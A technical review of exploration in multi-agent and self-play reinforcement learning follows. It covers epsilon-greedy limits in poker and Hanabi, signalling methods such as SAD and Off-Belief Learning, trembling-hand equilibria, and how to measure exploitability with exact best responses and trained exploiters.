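Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, measured the first kind of gap for zero-sum games in which both players see the whole state. Their learners use policy gradients with epsilon-greedy noise mixed in. For each opponent policy, they take a best response and divide how often it visits each state by how often games start there. The largest ratio is the minimax mismatch coefficient. They proved that the learners get close to an equilibrium after a number of games that grows polynomially with this coefficient, provided one learner takes much smaller steps than the other.

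If a best response visits states where no game ever starts, the coefficient is infinite and the proof gives no guarantee. Every poker hand starts from a fresh deal, so even if the result covered hidden information, it would still give no guarantee for ordinary poker self-play.

### A two-move bluff

Suppose a bluff takes two bets in a row. Betting once and then giving up loses 1 chip. Betting both times wins 2 chips on average, because the opponent folds so often. Not bluffing is worth 0. With two actions at each decision and epsilon at 0.06, the learner makes the non-greedy move 3% of the time.

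Suppose that an early second bet ran into a strong hand, which left the learner's estimate for the second bet at −2. Giving up costs only 1, so that is the greedy action. With Monte Carlo returns, the learner then values the first bet at

0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 2 = −0.91

This is accurate, given how the learner plays the second decision. With Q-learning's bootstrapped target, the value would be −1. In 10 million games, the learner makes the first bet about 300,000 times and follows it with the second about 9,000 times. Boltzmann exploration also tends to avoid the first bet, because the bet's estimated value is low.

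The learner can't discover that the first bet is good until it has learned to make the second. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate for the second bet needs 29 tries to rise from −2 to above −1, if each try returns the average of 2 chips. That takes about 32,000 games, because at this stage the learner makes both bets only through random exploration. The second bet then becomes the greedy action, which raises the value of the first bet to 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 1 = 1.91. The estimate for the first bet then needs 39 tries, or about 1,300 games, to rise from −0.91 to above zero.

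So the learner starts by correcting its estimate for the last decision and works backward, and the first correction takes nearly all the time. If the bluff took three bets, the learner would need about a million games just to correct its estimate for the third.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, measured how much training it takes to find a reward for the first time. In their test problem, a player walks along a cliff, and at each step one of two actions moves it forward while the other makes it fall off. The only reward is at the far end. When every attempt started at the beginning, training time grew exponentially with the length of the cliff. With the same walk and learning algorithm, training time grew only with the square of the length when attempts started near the end of a recorded success and the starting point moved back as the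 learner improved.

### When the memory loses the few good samples

After exploration reaches a rare situation, the learner still has to train on it. Suppose the Q-network trains on the last 200,000 moves, the memory size Heinrich and Silver used for Leduc hold'em, and each game adds five moves. The memory then covers 40,000 games. If each deviation has a 2% chance, the memory holds about 16 examples of a situation that takes two deviations to reach, and a training batch of 128 moves includes one about once every hundred updates. For a situation that takes three deviations, the memory holds no examples 73% of the time.

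If the learner replays each stored move twice on average, about one in seven drops out of the memory unused. At eight replays per move, which is typical for DQN on Atari, almost none do.

A replay memory can cover situations very unevenly even when there is no opponent. In a test from *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026), the data came from two connected rooms, and routine operation stayed mostly in the main one. The memory held about 275 samples for each square of the main room and about 12 for each square of the corridor and the second room.

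In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) draw moves for training more often when the network's estimate was far from the target. On the same kind of cliff walk, with a single success among many failures, this method cut the number of updates by orders of magnitude. DQN with prioritized replay also beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

Prioritized experience replay helps less in card games, where the learner's estimate is often far off simply because of the deal. Schaul and colleagues, who proposed the method, warn that noisy rewards can mislead it. A bluff that loses as the learner expected also produces a small error, so it gets a low priority. No method of sampling from memory can supply situations that never came up in play.

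Keeping older data is another option. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that a DQN-type agent usually did better on Atari when its memory held only moves from recent policies, but its scores dropped sharply on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games with very rare rewards. In self-play, old moves have another drawback, because they reflect how opponents used to play.

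### What hidden information adds

With hidden cards, a learner can visit an information state very often and still have little data on some of the true positions it covers. In two-player Texas hold'em, before any shared cards appear, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands. Suppose the learner has faced a certain bet 100,000 times with the same two cards. Suppose also that the bet is the opponent's greedy action with half of those hands, and that with the other half the opponent makes it only through random exploration, 2% of the time. The learner will then have faced each hand in the first half about 160 times and each hand in the second half about 3 times.

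If the opponent starts making the bet with the second group of hands, the learner's estimates will be wrong, and its data contain almost nothing about the new mix. A count of visits won't reveal this, because the learner has visited the information state many times. The problem grows with the amount of hidden information. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on search in such games, notes that the number of true positions behind one information state can grow exponentially when the game reveals little.

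Replay methods that favor unusual samples don't solve this. Saxena and Scheinker's method scores each stored move by its distance from the bulk of the data and draws distant moves more often. In their analysis, a rare group that looks the same as the common one is not drawn more often. Two positions within one information state look identical to the learning player, unless the designer also stores the hidden cards.

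The learner also gets little practice defending against attacks that rarely occur in self-play. In the two-move bluff, the defender faces the second bet in 0.09% of games. If its greedy reply is to fold, it tries calling in 3% of these games, or about 270 times in 10 million games. Its results look fine because the bluff is so rare, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can bluff every time and win 2 chips on average. This is why Fan and Farina argue that training has to account for hostile strategies, even those far from the final policy.

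If the attacker does discover the bluff, the defender soon gets plenty of practice against it and learns to call. The bluff then stops working, the attacker drops it, and the defender goes back to rarely facing it. A memory that keeps only recent moves will eventually lose the examples that taught the defender to call.

Opponents also keep changing. A situation that takes three deviations to reach is visited about once every 125,000 games. With a step size of 0.01, its estimate depends mostly on the last hundred or so samples, which span about 12 million games. The estimate therefore averages over opponents from all of training, many of whom have since changed how they play.

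### Repeating the random action

With ordinary epsilon-greedy, all sequences of k random moves are equally likely, so changing epsilon can't favor a promising sequence over a pointless one. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) makes sequences that repeat one action more likely. With probability epsilon, the learner picks a random action and a duration n, then repeats the action n times. The probability of duration n is proportional to 1/n², so 61% of durations are one step, but 6% are ten or more.

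Repeating exploratory actions makes long runs of the same action far more common. Some situations can be reached only if the learner raises four times in a row, against its greedy choice each time. With epsilon at 0.06 and three actions, ordinary epsilon-greedy reaches such a situation 1.6 times in 10 million games. With repeated actions, the learner has a 0.02 chance of starting to raise at the right moment and a 0.17 chance of continuing for at least four moves, which gives about 35,000 visits in the same number of games.

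Other sequences become rarer. If the learner has to raise and then check, both against its greedy choice, the first random spell must stop after exactly one move, which makes the sequence about 40% less likely. Longer spells also make the games noisier. In a game with ten decisions, a spell that starts at the first decision lasts 2.4 moves on average, so the same epsilon produces up to about twice as many random moves.

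Dabney and colleagues tested the method on four small problems with rare rewards, including a 23-by-23 grid with a single goal, and it clearly beat ordinary epsilon-greedy on all four. They also added it to R2D2, a strong Atari learner, and trained on 57 games. The median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8 times human level. Their measure of the agent's shortfall from human scores dropped from 0.102 to 0.077, so much of the benefit was on games where the agent was weak. A rival method that rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar screens did better on some of the hardest games, but its median was only 11.1.

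None of these tests involved an opponent who was also learning. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy when an action has different effects in different states, or when a wrong step ends the game. Both conditions apply to poker, where a raise with a strong hand means something different from a raise with a weak one, and a random fold ends the hand. The method is a better fit for games such as first-person shooters, where a player has to keep moving in one direction to reach a new position. It helps with a multi-street bluff only because the bluff repeats the same action.

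### When plain epsilon-greedy is enough

Epsilon-greedy works well in short games with few actions, where a single deviation is enough to show whether a move improves the result. In Kuhn poker, no hand has more than three moves. With epsilon at 0.06 and two actions, even three deviations in a row on one particular deal happen about 45 times in 10 million games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a policy-gradient learner. Exploration was not an obstacle in small card games until each move also required 10 to 20 exact steps across a grid.

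Dann and colleagues make the condition precise for a single learner in a fixed environment. The learner only has to find a better policy close to its current one, not the best policy, so the number of games needed depends on how many deviations it takes to reach the next improvement. In the worst case, this is the whole length H of the game, and the number of games needed grows like (|A|/epsilon)^H, where |A| is the number of actions. If a small reward appears every B steps along the right path, the exponent falls from H to B. With four actions, epsilon at 0.06 and a path of 13 steps, a reward every two steps cuts this factor from about 5 × 10²³ to about 4,400.

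When actions have no effect on what happens next, one deviation is always enough, and the factor is |A|/epsilon. Rewards can also mislead an epsilon-greedy learner. In one of the paper's grids, a trail of small rewards leads the learner away from the goal and into a corner, from which it would need exponentially many games to find the goal. In poker, a steady small profit from cautious play could similarly keep a learner from finding a long bluff that would earn more.

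Worst cases like these are less common in practice than the theory might suggest. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) found that in many of the single-player benchmark problems it examined, the best action for a player who moves at random afterward is also the best action for a perfect player. A simple algorithm based on this found an optimal policy faster than DQN in more than half of all the problems examined. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to problems with chance events.

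Even a tiny bluffing game can break that pattern. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 moves at random and has checked, player 2 earns an average of 0.5 chips by betting the queen, because a random opponent folds half the time, and 0 by checking. At equilibrium, player 2 never bets the queen after a check, because a sensible opponent folds the jack and calls with the king. The learner therefore has to face good opponents as well as see enough positions, and plain epsilon-greedy provides the positions only where the deviation count is low.

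## How random moves distort what the other players learn

In self-play, each player's random moves end up in the other players' training data. Each learner therefore learns the best reply to opponents who sometimes move at random, but the designer usually switches the randomness off after training. For most decisions the best reply stays the same, but it can change when two actions are nearly equal in value. Such near-ties are common in games with hidden information, because a player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must be indifferent between them.

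### The queen facing a bet

In Kuhn poker, player 1 may check a queen and then face a bet. If player 2 follows its equilibrium policy, it bets every king and one jack in three, so one bet in four is a bluff and player 1 does equally well by calling or folding. Calling is worth 4p − 2 chips, where p is the chance that the bet is a bluff, and folding always loses one chip. Calling is therefore better when p is above one in four.

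If player 2 keeps this policy but moves at random 10% of the time, it bets the jack with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the king with probability 0.95. The chance that a bet is a bluff rises to 0.35/1.30 = 0.269. Calling with a queen is then worth 0.077 chips more than folding on average, so the best reply is to always call with a queen.

Once the noise is turned off, player 2 can exploit this by betting its kings and never bluffing. A player 1 who otherwise plays an equilibrium policy then loses an extra 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand, depending on which equilibrium it follows with its other cards. It already loses 1/18 of a chip per hand because it acts first, so its total loss becomes two to three times as large.

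Any epsilon above zero favors calling, but the advantage shrinks as epsilon does. At an epsilon of 0.01, it is only 0.0075 chips. Because each call wins or loses two chips, a learner would need about 53,000 calls for the standard error of its average to fall to that size, compared with about 530 at an epsilon of 0.1.

When one action is clearly better than the others, an opponent's random moves don't change which action is best unless epsilon is large. Suppose player 1 checks every hand and player 2 holds a queen. Checking is worth 0 chips to player 2. Betting is worth −0.5 chips against an opponent who makes no random moves and −0.4 when epsilon is 0.1, and it becomes the better choice only when epsilon is above 0.5.

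Player 2 also learns, and if its opponent always calls with a queen, bluffing loses money, so player 2 bluffs less until its bets again contain one jack for every three kings. It bets the king 95% of the time, so it should bet the jack 31.7% of the time. Random moves supply some of those bluffs, so its learned strategy needs to bluff only 29.6% of the time instead of 33.3%. If the designer then removes the noise, player 2 bluffs too rarely, and an opponent who folds every queen gains about 0.012 chips per hand. With epsilon at 0.01, the gain is about 0.001.

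This is a reason to shrink epsilon gradually, so that player 2 has time to replace its accidental bluffs with deliberate ones. It also means that the random moves stored for imitation in neural fictitious self-play do further harm, because the other player's Q-network trains against the average policy that copies them.

### Removing the noise from the data

If player 1 were the only explorer in the Kuhn example, it would face a bluff exactly one time in four and its estimates would be unbiased. But the other player's records would come from games against an opponent that sometimes moves at random, so the designer would have to leave them out of training.

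Another option is to let everyone explore and then reweight the data, a form of off-policy correction. The learner multiplies each result by the probability of the opponent's move without the noise, divided by its probability with the noise. Self-play makes this possible because one program controls both players and has access to both probabilities. A bet with the jack gets a weight of 0.333/0.35 = 0.952, and a bet with the king gets 1/0.95 = 1.053. This restores the odds to one jack for every three kings.

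In longer games the weights multiply. Suppose the opponent makes ten decisions, each with three legal actions, and its noise-free policy is deterministic. With epsilon at 0.1, about half the games contain a move that this policy would never make. Those games get a weight of zero, and each of the rest gets a weight of about two.

Both methods therefore deprive the learner of practice against strange moves, which is a disadvantage if it will later face opponents who make them.

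### Noise among partners

Cooperative games have the same problem. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list "alter-exploration", meaning the exploration of the other learners, among the reasons independent learners fail to coordinate. If n players each explore with probability epsilon, the probability that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − epsilon)ⁿ. With epsilon at 0.1, that is 19% for two players and 41% for five.

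Suppose player 1 can choose a safe action that earns the team 7 points, or a risky one that earns 10 if its partner chooses the right action and loses 60 if it doesn't. The partner has two actions, and its greedy one is right. With epsilon at 0.1, the partner chooses the wrong one 5% of the time, so the risky action averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 points. Player 1 learns to play safe, although the risky action would earn 10 every time once exploration was turned off. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a partner's random move can change the rest of the game, which makes the final result a poor guide to the quality of the learner's own moves.

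### How noise blurs a signal

Partners who hold hidden information have a further difficulty, because they communicate through their moves. Hanabi, where you see everyone's cards except your own, is the standard test. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile for each color in ascending order. On your turn you can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one color or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

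Good teams attach extra meanings to these moves. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019), one trained pair used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it next more than 80% of the time. This works only if the partner can tell a deliberate hint from a random one.

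Hu and Foerster worked out how much epsilon-greedy interferes. Let B(h) be the probability a player gives to hidden facts h before its partner moves, u the move it sees, u*(h) the partner's greedy action if h is true, and |U| the number of actions. Bayes' rule gives:

P(h | u) = [ (1 − epsilon) × 1{u = u*(h)} + epsilon/|U| ] × B(h) / (the same expression summed over all h)

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without noise, it rules out every h for which the partner would have acted differently. With noise, the epsilon/|U| term prevents any of those h from being ruled out.

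Suppose the partner holds one of two equally likely cards and has three actions. Its greedy policy picks the first action with card A and the second with card B. You see it take the first action.

| Epsilon | Chance of the action with card A | Chance with card B | Your belief in card A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.966 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

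Random moves distort rare signals much more. If a move is the greedy action in only 1% of the possible situations and there are 20 actions, then with epsilon at 0.1 a player that sees the move can be only 65% sure that its partner meant it. The partner then has less reason to send the signal, so the two players may never learn to use it.

### Showing partners the greedy action

To remedy this, Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) has each player choose two actions during training, an epsilon-greedy one and a greedy one. The player takes the epsilon-greedy action in the game, and its partners also receive the greedy one as an extra input. The partners can then update their beliefs as if there were no noise, while the learner still finds out what happens after random moves. After training, epsilon is zero, so the greedy action is the move everyone sees and the players need no private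 channel.

The first test of the idea used a small game in which two players each hold one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second player sees that action before choosing its own. If both always choose their second action, they score 8 whatever the cards are. To score 10 every time, the first player's action must reveal its card. Plain independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points. Also showing the second player the first player's greedy action during training raised the average to 9.97 over 100 runs.

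The Hanabi tests compared SAD with two baselines. In independent Q-learning, each player treats its partners as part of the environment and doesn't correct for their exploration. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up one value per player to estimate the value of the team's joint action, so the maximum in the learning target is taken over all the players' actions. SAD also uses this joint value. The table gives average scores over 13 training runs, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

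| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 (43.9%) | 23.83 (45.0%) | 23.87 (47.9%) |
| 3 | 23.02 (26.2%) | 23.71 (41.2%) | 23.69 (41.1%) |
| 4 | 21.99 (10.2%) | 23.03 (23.6%) | 23.27 (29.4%) |
| 5 | 20.60 (2.3%) | 21.18 (2.3%) | 22.06 (7.2%) |

SAD made no difference with three players. Hu and Foerster count the other three cases as significant improvements, but only the five-player one is clear, with SAD ahead of VDN by more than three standard errors. The two-player and four-player gaps in average score are only about one standard error each. For three to five players, scores were also still rising when training stopped after 72 hours, so some of the difference may come from learning speed.

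The gains may also have been modest because there was little noise to remove. At the average epsilon of about 0.7% in these runs, the belief in the two-card example is already 99.8%.

Hu and Foerster also added a second training task, in which the network predicts hidden features of the game. This raised the score of the best two-player run from 24.01 to 24.08 points but lowered average scores with three, four and five players.

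### Two other ways to read a partner

The Bayesian Action Decoder, which came before SAD, randomizes the choice of a plan instead of the choice of a single move. An imaginary coordinator, who sees only what all the players know, randomly draws a plan that lists one action for every hand the player about to move might hold. All players start with the same random seed, so they all know the plan. The player then makes the move listed for its own hand.

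Suppose the plan is "first action with card A, third action with card B". A partner who sees the third action knows the card is B, even if nobody has tried this plan before. The team can therefore try new signals and still understand them.

The drawback is that the program has to track beliefs explicitly. Two-player Hanabi has about 6 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, so Foerster and colleagues treated the cards as roughly independent and sampled 3,000 hands for each belief update during training. Their program averaged 24.17 points with two players, compared with 23.92 for a network that had a good belief input but no such decoding. Under the stricter rule that a team scores zero if it loses all its lives, the program averaged 23.92. SAD's two-player average was about the same under that rule, with a much simpler method and much less computation.

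Both methods produce partners who understand each other because they trained together. If you pair players from two separate training runs (cross-play), their signals usually don't match. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by having each player interpret past moves as if a fixed earlier policy had made them, while still assuming that everyone will play well from now on.

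At level 1, the earlier policy is uniformly random, so a move reveals nothing about the mover's cards, as in the bottom row of the two-card table. Players then rely only on the literal meaning of hints. At level 2, players interpret past moves as if they came from the level 1 policy, and so on.

To train the player, the program samples a possible hidden hand from a belief network trained on the earlier policy's games. It then uses the current policy to simulate the partner's next move from that hand and takes the result as the learning target.

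A toy game shows why it matters to treat past and future moves separately. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Players trained together by ordinary self-play agree on a code for the light, but when players from separate runs are paired, half the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10 points. If Alice instead trains against a Bob who guesses at random, she learns to quit, the most extreme form of the noisy-partner bias. With Off-Belief Learning, she ignores the light and lets Bob see the pet, and the pair scores 5 points whichever runs the players come from.

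The next table gives two-player Hanabi scores. The human-like bot learned by imitating games that people played online.

| Method | Same run | Separate runs | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD players had a different network design, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points in cross-play. The level 1 result also shows that a team with no private code can score almost 21 out of 25.

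### Hanabi since 2021

Newer programs have beaten all of these scores. Ataraxos, which adds search during play, averages 24.65 points with two players and 24.41 with five. Its two-player team gets a perfect score in 78% of games.

Good cross-play has also turned out to require less specialized training methods than researchers thought. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards spreading probability over several actions. After training, each player always took its most probable action. With two players, raising the weight of the bonus, called the entropy coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed the score within a run (24.51 to 24.48) but raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. With three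 players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

In this case more noise during training helped. A private code works only if both partners follow it reliably. When both have to spread their probability across many actions, arbitrary codes lose their value and separate runs settle on the same policy. Forkel and colleagues proved that this happens when the coefficient is high enough and the players store their policies in tables and follow the exact gradient.

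They also found where it fails. In their version of the pet game, letting Bob see the pet loses 3 points, and with a high enough coefficient Alice learns to do it. When they raised the penalty to 8 points, letting him see it was still the best policy that separate runs could share, since it earns 2 points and quitting earns 1. But at the coefficients that made separate runs compatible, Alice quit, because Bob's choices were so noisy in training that she couldn't rely on him to guess correctly after seeing the pet.

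### Why some mistakes are useful

Random moves also give players practice in situations that good play never reaches. Suppose a sensible player 2 would never make a certain bet, whatever its card. If player 2 makes that bet anyway, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so player 1's belief about player 2's card is undefined.

A Nash equilibrium puts few limits on player 1's reply to the odd bet. Suppose the bet loses player 2 three chips against a good reply and one chip against a clumsy one. Both replies discourage the bet, so both can be part of an equilibrium. A player whose equilibrium strategy includes the clumsy reply still can't lose on average over both seats, but it wins less than it could when an opponent makes the odd bet.

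In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a solution in which every player's hand trembles, so that each legal move has at least a tiny chance of being played by mistake. Every situation can then be reached, so every belief is defined and every reply has to be a good one. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is the limit of the equilibria of these games as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

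Epsilon-greedy training does something similar. If the odd bet isn't the greedy action with any card, only the epsilon/|U| terms remain in the belief formula. These terms cancel, so the player keeps the belief it had before the bet.

That belief rests on the assumption that mistakes are equally common with every card. If player 2 made the odd bet by accident three times as often with a jack as with a king, a player who started out undecided should be 75% sure that it faces the jack. An opponent who makes the odd bet on purpose will choose which cards to do it with, so neither figure may be right. (Starting training games from chosen positions can skew beliefs too, if the hidden cards in those positions don't occur in the proportions that real play would produce.)

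Later algorithms treat the trembles, or forced mistakes, as part of the policy they compute. In 2017, Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm adapted counterfactual regret minimization, a standard way of computing poker equilibria, to games in which every action must have at least a set minimum probability. These methods lower the minimum to bring the solution close to an equilibrium of the original game.

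In Kuhn poker, when every action must have a probability of at least 5%, player 2 bets the king 95% of the time after a check and the jack 31.7% of the time. Lowering the minimum to 0.5% changes these to 99.5% and 33.2%, close to the equilibrium values of 100% and 33.3%. A self-play designer can try to get similarly close to equilibrium by lowering epsilon slowly, with enough games at each level for the players to adjust. The noise is most useful in a program that will face people, because people make unusual bets that a strong training opponent would avoid.

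## Detecting an exploration failure

A self-play learner's own results can't show what its exploration missed. In a two-player zero-sum game, one copy wins what the other loses, so the average over both seats is zero however badly they play. The designer therefore has to test the policy separately. The most reliable test is to compute its exact exploitability, but this is feasible only in fairly small games. In larger ones, the designer has to combine trained opponents, matches and direct probes of suspect positions.

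### Exact exploitability

In Kuhn poker, a program can find the best response by trying every deterministic plan. Each seat has six information states with two actions each, which makes 64 plans. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) used this method and got an exploitability of 11/24 of a chip for a player who always moves at random, and zero for an equilibrium. Readers can check their own exploitability code against these two numbers.

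For larger games, Rudolph and colleagues released a program called exp-a-spiel, which they used to compare seven learning algorithms. It covers five games.

| Game | Game states | Information states | First player's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
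| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In Liar's Dice, both players roll in secret, then take turns making claims about all the dice together, such as "two fours", each higher than the last, until one calls the other a liar. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, and the other tries to connect the left and right sides. The dark and phantom games hide the opponent's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell discovers the piece and chooses another cell or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn.

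The program computes exploitability in three steps.

1. It looks up the policy at every information state, including those that training never reached. For each sequence of a player's own moves, it multiplies the probabilities to get that player's factor in the reach probability. The resulting list, called the sequence form, is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree.
2. It holds one player's list fixed and goes through the game once to work out what each of the other player's sequences is worth. In the board games, it splits this work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves and runs the parts in parallel.
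3. It finds the best response by starting at the last decisions, picking the most valuable action at each information state and passing the values back to earlier decisions.

On a 24-core processor, exp-a-spiel computes the best responses in 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 for the tic-tac-toe games and 47 for the Hex games. OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games for research, ran out of memory on all five. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds, compared with 0.45 for exp-a-spiel.

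High exploitability doesn't always mean that learning has failed, because the policy may still be improving. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* counted a learner as stuck only if its exploitability was at least 0.02 at each of the last three checkpoints and varied by no more than 0.005 across them. By that rule, none of the eight runs of a standard equilibrium solver on Kuhn poker was stuck.

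Ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex is a poor test of whether a learner can randomize its actions. The first player can force a win with a fixed sequence of tries, so a learner that can't randomize can still play that seat perfectly.

### Why Leduc poker is a poor test of exploration

Rudolph and colleagues list 24 earlier papers on learning in games with hidden information, and about 20 of them measured exploitability in Leduc poker. A learner that trains for 10 million moves, as in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, visits each of Leduc's 936 information states about 10,700 times on average. In abrupt Dark Hex, the same learner can visit at most 37% of the information states, even if it never visits one twice.

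Success in Leduc therefore depends on getting the probabilities exactly right in situations the learner sees constantly, whereas in a large game the learner has to play well in situations it has never seen. A good Leduc score is almost no evidence of good exploration, but a bad one suggests that the learner has trouble with mixing, noise or precision. A small card game starts to test exploration only when designers extend it, as Lanier and colleagues did by adding moves across a grid.

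### Training an exploiter

When a game is too large to compute exploitability exactly, the designer can freeze the policy and train a new learner, the exploiter, to beat it. Any single-player learning method works because the frozen policy is part of the exploiter's environment. The exploiter's average winnings over both seats approximate the policy's exploitability.

This number is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent would win, because the exploiter may not have found the best line of play. It may also explore as badly as the learner did. For example, an epsilon-greedy exploiter that stops training before it discovers a two-bet or three-bet bluff will make the policy look safe.

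*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training DQN exploiters, one for each seat, against frozen checkpoints. In a three-player version, the exploiters won only about 0.25 units per round against the later checkpoints. But DQN normally explores by epsilon-greedy, so the low figure could mean either that Solly is strong or that the exploiters explored too poorly to find its weaknesses.

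The exploiter also usually gets much less training than the policy it attacks. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested policies for Liar's Dice with five dice each, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each game has at least 10²⁰ information states. Their exploiter used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient method, and trained for 10,000 updates, or about 41 million moves, while the policies had trained for about 250,000 updates. The exploiter also had an entropy bonus, which pulls it away from a pure best response.

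*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) measured how much of a policy's exploitability a trained exploiter can miss. The exploiter combined a neural network with search, and it could use the opponent's frozen policy to infer the opponent's likely hidden cards. The paper compared it with local best response, an older method that looks a few moves ahead and relies on hand-written poker rules. The test used a simplified Texas hold'em and three very weak players whose true exploitability could be calculated.

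| Frozen player | Share found by the trained exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each exploiter missed about a third of what it could have won against a player that the other exploiter beat almost perfectly. Local best response also sometimes wins less when it can fold, call, bet the pot or go all in than when it can only fold or call.

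Several cheap precautions make the number more trustworthy.

- Run the exploiter on a smaller game with a known answer. In Leduc poker, the neural-network version of Timbers and colleagues' exploiter found 86% of the exploitability of random play, and a table-based version found more than 99%.
- Train several exploiters and keep the best result. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained ten with different random seeds in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, and 5×5 Battleship. The average of the ten was always lower than the best.
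- Use different learning methods as well as different seeds. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on games with thousands of agents, takes the highest score from three. They came within 6% of each other, which is reassuring, but three methods that explore alike could all miss the same weakness.
- Compare the exploiter with the policy itself. A best response must earn at least as much in a seat as the tested policy earns there, since it could simply copy that policy. Holeček and Lisý flagged one result because their exploiter fell short of this.

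The best of ten scores is partly luck, so the designer should replay the winning exploiter on fresh games before reporting its score.

Agents with strong results have lost to better attacks. Local best response beat a surprising number of the programs that had won the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat an agent they had trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for chess and Go. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a self-play program far stronger than any human, with an encircling tactic that a trained exploiter had found. Self-play had left a weakness that a person could exploit even in Go, which has no hidden information.

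Timbers and colleagues also recommend recording how much training the exploiter needs. In chess, a strong program that loses to one clever line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but the exploiter needs far more training to beat the strong program.

### Head-to-head matches

Matches between programs take little compute to run in any game, and Fan and Farina note that researchers often rely on them because best responses are hard to evaluate in large games. A match shows which of two programs wins, but not how either would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

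Even an equilibrium opponent may not reveal an exploration failure. In Kuhn poker, a player 2 who never bluffs does just as well against an equilibrium player 1 as one who bluffs correctly, and does worse only once player 1 starts folding every queen. Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in Leduc poker, where a near-equilibrium program beat a policy-gradient learner by 0.72 chips per hand, while a best response would have won 2.39. Measured by its losses to a best response, the learner was slightly worse than a player who moves at random.

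Cycles also make the ranking depend on who takes part. Suppose that three rock-paper-scissors players each throw a different favorite 80% of the time and each of the other two throws 10% of the time. The paper player beats the rock player by an average of 0.49 points a game, the scissors player beats the paper player by the same margin, and the rock player beats the scissors player by the same margin. All three are equally exploitable. The paper player finishes first if a second rock player joins, and the rock player finishes first if a second scissors player joins instead. A perfect player, who throws everything equally often, breaks even on average against every opponent and finishes behind the winner in both cases.

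A new version that beats the previous one may not be better, because in a cycle each version can beat the one before it forever. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for testing learners, notes that self-play makes cycling worse. In six of its larger games, it scores two learners against a single pre-trained opponent produced by one of the two methods under test. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that take advantage of one opponent's quirks and are themselves easy to exploit.

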